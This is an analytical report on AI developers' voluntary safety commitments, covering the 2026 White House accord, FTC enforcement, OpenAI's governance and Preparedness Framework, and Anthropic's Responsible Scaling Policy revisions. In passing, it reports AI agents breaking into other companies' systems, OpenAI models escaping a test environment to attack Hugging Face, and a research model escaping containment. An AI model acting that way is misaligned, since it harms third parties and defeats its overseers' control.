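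*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed all 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice from among the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of the shortfall with methods already known.

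Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and did not clearly state who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Defining this was central to the Seoul promise, because a company that has not said what risk is intolerable can always claim that a model is below the threshold. Several companies measured their models' risk relative to models competitors had already released, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together.

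Some companies had also weakened their published frameworks without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders cannot easily tell such weakening from legitimate revision unless a company logs and explains its changes. Anthropic, the top scorer, later changed its own framework under the same leadership.

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with good practices but a thin document will score badly. The companies did, however, promise in Seoul to put their practices in writing. The standard is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power had decades of accidents to learn from.

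A broader measure is slightly more encouraging about the industry's direction. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of outside experts grades companies on their safety practices, using public information and a questionnaire. Between the July and December 2025 editions, OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C, while Anthropic stayed at C+. No company got more than a D in either edition for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

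Google DeepMind objected that the July index missed much of its safety work, a fair complaint about any ranking that relies so heavily on public documents. The institute also changed its indicators between editions, so a one-step rise may mean little.

### From a call to slow down to an accord

On 12 September 2026 the heads of leading AI laboratories called for slower development of frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and 55% of Americans polled later that month said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

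Seventeen days later, several of these executives met Trump at the White House and signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four steps:

1. Each company puts in place "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
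2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

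None of the four steps requires a company to slow down, withhold a model that fails an audit or publish the auditor's findings. In that respect the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to hold back a model that was too dangerous. It also falls well short of what the laboratory heads had asked for on 12 September. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had been the loudest advocate of a slower pace. After signing, he said that the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

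The accord's second step would strengthen internal audit, the area where existing frameworks were weakest. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on it. But an internal team needs the power to make managers listen. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

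"Independent" oversight may also be less independent than it sounds. Companies choose their own auditors and presumably pay them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so the directors on an independent committee would owe their seats to him.

### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump signed the accord with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Both had been among the first seven companies to make promises to Biden. xAI signed the accord, though it was never publicly identified as a signatory of the Biden commitments.

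Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. But a constitution binds people who never signed it, while a moral obligation of this kind falls mainly on the person who gave their word. Pichai's personal signature makes breaking the promise more embarrassing for him than for his successor. Trump's signature does not make the accord law. It is not an executive order and contains no instructions for officials, so a later president would have nothing to revoke and could simply stop mentioning it.

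Opinions differed on the accord's value. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called it a positive step in many ways but found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger, according to CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). CP24 also noted that the companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they pledged.

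### Who checks

Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee the accord, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the government's personnel office and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

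The Force's stated job is to coordinate federal work on AI and to consult groups such as consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That is a much wider task than checking whether six companies have hired auditors, though the Force may still turn out to be the monitor that Trump promised. Stan adds that the Force has no budget or statutory authority, and that the accord has no timeline or penalties.

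Within days the Force nevertheless announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Force was responding to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. The requirement goes further than the accord, in which companies had not promised to report incidents externally. But the Force has no statutory authority and cannot fine a company that refuses, so the requirement depends on cooperation or on an agency with legal powers.

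### When a broken promise is a deceptive practice

The FTC is one such agency. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it may be able to enforce a voluntary promise. Under its 1983 policy statement, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

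Breaking a promise is not automatically deceptive, because a company may have meant the promise and later changed its mind. The case for deception is much stronger if the company never intended to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after breaking it.

Privacy cases show how this works when a company changes owners or policies. Toysmart, an online toy shop, had promised never to share its customers' data, then failed in 2000 and put its customer list up for sale. The FTC sued, and Toysmart's majority owner, a Disney subsidiary, eventually paid to have the list destroyed. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, of loosening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had collected under the old ones. Companies can usually change a promise for the future, but they risk a lawsuit if they change it for people who have already relied on it.

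This law applies less clearly to AI safety promises. If a hospital chose a chatbot because its developer promised external testing, and the developer did none, the promise would probably be material. But a promise to guard model weights mostly protects people who are not customers, and few buyers choose a product because of it. It would also be hard to prove that "robust" controls were not robust. The third and fourth steps of the 2026 accord are easier to test because they involve whether a company has an external auditor and a board committee.

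The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to write "robust" instead of naming a test and a date. It also gives a company that no longer intends to keep a promise a reason to withdraw it openly, since leaving it on the website could mislead new customers. Open withdrawal is better for the public than quiet neglect, but it still ends the commitment. A company that never promised anything avoids the legal risk. There is no evidence that this risk was why Anthropic removed its text in 2025 or why Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign in 2026.

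The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. But it can obtain an order, typically lasting 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order that followed earlier broken privacy promises. In this way, a voluntary promise can become a legal duty that outlasts several chief executives.

But the FTC's priorities also change with the government. In December 2024, under Biden, the FTC imposed an order on Rytr, an AI writing service, over a tool that could generate fake customer reviews. A year later, under Ferguson, it cancelled the order, citing Trump's AI action plan.

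Ferguson has been tougher on the largest developers. On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands, each more than 50 pages long, as part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. According to Curi, it asked about safety incidents and safeguards and requested marketing materials, which would let its lawyers compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The accord did not prompt the investigation, which began before the OpenAI incident that set off the September alarm, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

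Ferguson's two roles make it harder to predict what will happen next. He was present when the companies signed the accord, he helps lead a body meant to work with them, and he is investigating two of them. If Trump decided that the accord was enough, the investigation could end without any change in the law or in the companies' conduct.

State attorneys general enforce similar laws and do not answer to the president. On the day the FTC made its demands, a group of them sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

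## OpenAI's board, charter and safety teams from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's founders wanted a stronger safeguard than public promises, so they put the company under a nonprofit whose directors had a duty to its mission. In November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days. He has otherwise led OpenAI throughout this period, so most changes to its commitments happened under the same leader, though the people meant to oversee him changed repeatedly.

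### A company under a nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a subsidiary that could take investment. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors in the subsidiary's agreement that the mission came before their profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and chose its own members. Investors had no vote, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake.

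The OpenAI Charter, published in 2018, defines the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. The charter is a statement of principles rather than a founding legal document, so the company could rewrite it as easily as any other policy. It also declares that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, but humanity cannot sue, so in practice only the directors and state attorneys general could hold the nonprofit to its purpose.

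OpenAI's most specific promise in the charter was to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI itself would decide whether a project qualified.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left this promise out, according to Euronews (2026). The 2018 charter was still on its website in June, so a reader of both could not tell whether the promise still held.

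### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and AI policy researcher Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chair, which they could do without anyone else's consent. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision just before the public did.

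Brockman resigned that evening. Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, but on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Hours later Microsoft announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. By the end of Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed.

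Late on Tuesday the board agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

The board's vote to remove Altman failed, although no court overturned it, because the directors controlled a legal entity whose most valuable assets were employees, who could leave. California law generally prevents employers from stopping staff who want to join a competitor. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, had a licence to its existing technology and offered jobs to its employees, so they could have continued much the same work for an owner with no duty to OpenAI's mission. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that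 valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt.

Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That might have been true if a collapse would have stopped the work, but Microsoft was ready to hire the staff, so the work would mainly have moved out of the nonprofit's control. Employees, investors and Microsoft had no formal veto, but together they could make the board's decision unworkable.

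The board gave staff almost no evidence for the removal, even after they asked, and had not lined up a successor they would follow. The episode shows that legal authority was not enough for the board to prevail. If it had explained its decision and had such a successor ready, it might have kept the support of some staff.

### Why the directors acted

The board's public statement said, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors and that this had hindered their work.

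The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not the full report. The firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had not removed him over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

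Toner gave a different account that May. She said that Altman had withheld information for years and given directors inaccurate information about safety procedures, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Taylor responded by pointing to the review's finding on product safety. Fortune (2024) reported that, before his removal, Altman had criticised Toner for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised OpenAI. In 2025 Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

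These accounts can be reconciled. Directors learn about a company's safety work largely from its chief executive. If they stop believing the chief executive, they cannot oversee safety properly, even if no particular product worries them. But the directors did not present the removal as an attempt to enforce a specific safety commitment, so it would be a stretch to treat it as one.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

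In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led it. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Safety commitments rarely include a figure, though this figure was less clear than it looked.

The pledge covered a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company grew. OpenAI later reported capacity of about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, which would have been about 7% of capacity in 2024 and 2% in 2025. These percentages are rough because "secured" could also include capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

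In May 2024 several people familiar with the team's work told reporters anonymously that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for processors, and that the team never received close to the amount it was promised. OpenAI published no figures that could settle the matter. Leike partly supported their account when he resigned that month, saying that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sutskever had announced his departure a few days earlier. OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months into its four-year plan, and spread its work among other researchers.

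That August Altman described the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety work across the whole company. The new wording removed the 2023 baseline, which could make the promise larger, but it also widened what counted towards it. In 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. This monitoring is useful and could count under the second version of the pledge, but it is not the research that the company originally promised to support.

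Management could therefore weaken the pledge by turning down requests one at a time, without a vote or an announcement. Outsiders could not have detected this without help from insiders. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers also let it cancel the vested shares of departing staff who refused to promise not to criticise it. The company dropped the practice after reporters revealed it.

### Later teams and committees

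OpenAI created or reorganised several other safety teams, and most did not last long under the same name.

| Team | Job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI smarter than people | Closed in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Closed by February 2026 |
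| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks and planning safeguards | Reportedly split up in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

Closing a team did not necessarily end its work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that all seven members of Mission Alignment moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". He left the company in July 2026. The number of people doing the work might be a better measure, but OpenAI does not publish it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety had fallen that year from about 30 to about 16. This was one former employee's count, and he was already critical of the company.

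Board oversight became somewhat stronger. In May 2024 the board set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee gained the power to delay a model's release until the company dealt with its concerns.

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left during a reorganisation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that safety work should be integrated with model development and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly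 leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a separate head of preparedness.

Chen's argument has some merit. A safety team that sees a model only shortly before launch can find a problem too late to fix it easily, whereas one that works alongside the developers can change how they train the model. But one executive is now responsible both for advancing research and for deciding when it is too dangerous. A safety researcher who wants to delay a launch has to persuade a manager who may miss their own targets as a result.

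Weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI told The Next Web that the team still existed, with leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reporting to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Both sides agree that different people lead the work on each risk, but they dispute whether those people still form a team and whether anyone below Jain considers the risks together. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

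Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed further departures, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. The heads of operations, applications and revenue also stepped down or announced their departures in 2026, so general turnover may partly explain the safety departures. Even so, turnover removes people who remember why a policy exists and who might object if managers stop following it.

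### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025 it decided that the nonprofit would keep control, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change.

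OpenAI completed a revised restructuring plan in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. The plan removed the limit on investors' returns. The Foundation's stake was estimated at $130 billion, based on a valuation of about $500 billion for OpenAI, but The Fletcher School warned that no market price could confirm the estimate.

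The Foundation's control rests on special voting rights, so it does not need a majority of the shares. The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan on several conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- When those directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
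- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can require safeguards or stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people without seats on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

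The second condition goes further than Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations because it leaves OpenAI's directors no other interests to balance against safety. Its effect depends largely on who decides whether a question is about safety. Directors could treat the launch date of a new model as a commercial matter, much as Unilever treated the sale of Ben & Jerry's Israeli business as an operational one.

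The Foundation is also less independent than the list suggests. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly have been supervising themselves. The Foundation's wealth now depends on OpenAI's share price. If stopping a release cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion it could otherwise spend on charitable work.

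### Who can enforce the conditions

The two attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its undertakings. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said the concessions he had won would ensure that charitable assets served their intended purpose. Both attorneys general are elected, so a successor could take less interest in OpenAI even if the agreements stayed the same.

Stockholders have a narrower route, because they need a 2% stake to sue over how the directors balance interests. At a company value of $500 billion, that stake is worth $10 billion. Microsoft and the Foundation qualify, but an ordinary shareholder does not.

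Users, employees and the wider public cannot enforce any of the conditions, but they can complain to an attorney general, who may or may not act. They may also have trouble detecting violations, because much of what the conditions govern happens in private meetings.

This still gives the mission more protection than it had in 2023, because officials outside the company now have specific promises to enforce. But no attorney general could make the staff stay, so the conditions would not prevent them from threatening to leave again if the Foundation dismissed a popular chief executive.

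The restructuring also drew attention because OpenAI removed "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, as Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The change probably matters less than the conditions. The 2018 charter's one-sentence mission didn't include the word either, although the next sentence promised to build "safe and beneficial AGI".

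### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, alleging that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business for private gain. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, so he had commercial as well as charitable reasons to sue.

After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that he planned to appeal. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that an appeal would probably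 depend on when Musk should have realised that OpenAI had changed, which would again leave open whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

The result shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce a mission that erodes gradually. Musk filed the case in August 2024, so the three-year limit reached back to August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. A donor may have little evidence at the first sign of change, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the evidence is clear. The case did make internal documents and testimony public, including Sutskever's.

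Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed papers for a stock market listing. It had not decided on the timing and said some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026).

The filing did not change the Foundation's voting rights. The business changed more visibly, as Altman told staff to cut back on "side quests" and OpenAI closed its video app, Sora. The Next Web reported that the company described the changes to Preparedness as part of the same streamlining. It is hard to say how far the planned listing caused the Preparedness changes, because OpenAI had been moving safety staff between teams since 2024.

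If OpenAI listed its shares, more shareholders could sue over how its directors balance competing interests, because the stake needed to sue would fall to $2 million of stock. Investors could also sue if the prospectus misled them about OpenAI's safety practices. But these lawsuits protect investors, most of whom will care more about the share price than about risks to everyone else.

### The Preparedness Framework and its clause on rivals

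OpenAI published its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. It sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, "High" and "Critical". Under the framework, OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, but management makes the decision.

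The 2025 version made testing for the ability to spread disinformation optional, where it had been mandatory. It also added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that before doing so it would:

1. rigorously confirm that the risks in the wider world had changed
2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment
3. assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
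4. keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 60%. OpenAI could argue that cutting its own figure to 70% would add little to the total danger, because criminals can already use the rival's model. This reduction would satisfy the fourth condition and perhaps the third. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would determine how far the others could weaken their safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism soon after it appeared.

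The clause can reasonably be defended. Removing a restriction that no longer prevents any harm may be what the first section called justified revision, and the second condition would at least make the change public. But OpenAI judges all four conditions itself, at a time when it stands to gain customers by relaxing its safeguards. It did not invoke the clause in its August and September 2026 announcements about its most dangerous model.

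Other parts of the framework are vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" and notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities. In July 2026, just after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) also questioned whether the company was following the rules it did have. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, which should have triggered protections against the model misbehaving when staff used it heavily for research.

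### The training pause of August 2026

OpenAI's own documents confirm that it paused some training that summer. They give two causes, the Hugging Face incident and the framework.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

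On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. This form of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. The largest planned run was still on hold, and the company restarted it on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and said its safeguards were good enough for release.

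Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety, and reported that the framework committed the company to pausing at the Critical threshold. The causes are less clear. On 18 August OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but two weeks later it said the two-week pause followed that incident and was meant to strengthen its training systems. The framework probably contributed most to the restrictions on Astra itself. Even without it, OpenAI would have had strong reasons to secure its systems, because its models had just attacked another company.

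The pause was real and required sacrifice, and it came after the July reorganisation, so putting safety under a research executive did not prevent it. But it lasted only a few weeks and came soon after a public failure, which made the promise fairly easy to keep. A year-long pause with a rival about to overtake would be a much better test of the commitment.

OpenAI also decided for itself when the run could resume, although it had promised to involve government agencies and outside organisations in testing Astra. It paused training again in September after an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on the 20th, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

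In its August announcement, the company said it would revise the framework to cover training and release together. Management can do this by publishing a new version, but parts of the framework are now connected to legal requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document applying some of its practices to requirements in California and the European Union, so a later management that weakened those practices might have to answer to a regulator.

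## Anthropic's safety policy, which changed under the same leaders

Anthropic is a useful comparison with OpenAI because its safety policy changed while its leaders stayed, so a change of leader cannot explain the new policy. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 to put more emphasis on safety, and Dario Amodei has been chief executive since then. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a much narrower one.

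### What the 2023 policy promised about pausing

Anthropic calls its safety framework the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Paul Christiano, who later became head of AI safety at the American testing centre, had been developing the underlying idea with the evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths that would not have happened without an AI model. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. The models of 2023 were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

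Each level required two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft, had to be ready before training continued, and deployment measures before anyone used the model. If Anthropic could not meet these requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

Staff would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. The tests would trigger when the model was still about a factor of six below the level of real concern. If a model fell just short of the trigger in one test, the next test would catch it after fourfold growth, before it had grown sixfold.

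If a test triggered and the containment measures were not ready, staff had to pause training and study the danger. What they did next depended on what they found:

- If the test had been too cautious, they would write a better one, update the policy and continue.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place.
- If the model had already passed that level, they would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

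The policy strengthened this promise in two other ways. Anthropic would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and a footnote rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models could make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable. The main exception was that in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, Anthropic might loosen the rules after consulting governments.

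*Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to British proposals for such policies, called the pause promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's own policy. One weakness of the promise was that Anthropic wrote the tests, ran them and judged whether a warning was real. Another was that its board could rewrite the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors, without needing the trust's consent.

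### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the promise but loosened the rules for carrying it out. Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold safety margin and extended the testing interval from three months to six, because the old schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than well. Early signs of self-replication, which had previously triggered level 3 safeguards automatically, now led to more tests.

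In 2025 Anthropic changed two of its safety rules shortly before they would have applied. In 2023 it had promised to define its tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. On 14 May it decided that level 3 security did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections.

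Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards. That may be right, but when a company decides that a requirement is unnecessary a week before it applies, outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have met it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

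### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It sets out the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do. Separately, it recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
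|---|---|---|
| Duty to delay | Whenever safeguards fall behind the model's abilities | Only for "highly capable" models, in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Rivals' dangerous models | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Can justify going ahead, if Anthropic explains why |
| Money for a pause | Anthropic plans its finances to afford one | No such clause |
| Future safeguards | Specific lists, written before training reaches the next level | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained |
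| Disclosure | Test results after release, where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Outside review | No general requirement | Yearly check of procedures; review of some risk reports |
| Changes to the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The same, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |

In February, "highly capable" meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must also delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

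These conditions leave a large gap. If one rival is level with Anthropic and has weak safeguards, neither condition applies and Anthropic may carry on. That is close to normal for the industry, where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei has written. For less capable models, the policy does not expressly require a delay, although Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

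The disclosure duties are stricter than before. In its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic must describe the threats, the evidence and the safeguards, and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significant extra risk. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies on its rivals' conduct to justify going ahead, it must compare its safeguards with theirs. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, but it describes these goals as "not hard commitments".

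Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. In April it gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, requires the company to disclose every redaction in its public reports. But it restricts the fully unredacted versions to a group of at least 200 employees, whereas all staff with normal clearance could read them before. In cases that the two conditions do not cover, Anthropic now says it "would strongly consider pausing". A later chief executive could comply by considering a pause and deciding against it.

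Anthropic revoked the pause promise openly but kept the policy's name. Outsiders now learn more about the risks Anthropic takes, but the company is freer to take them.

### The company's reasons and the replies

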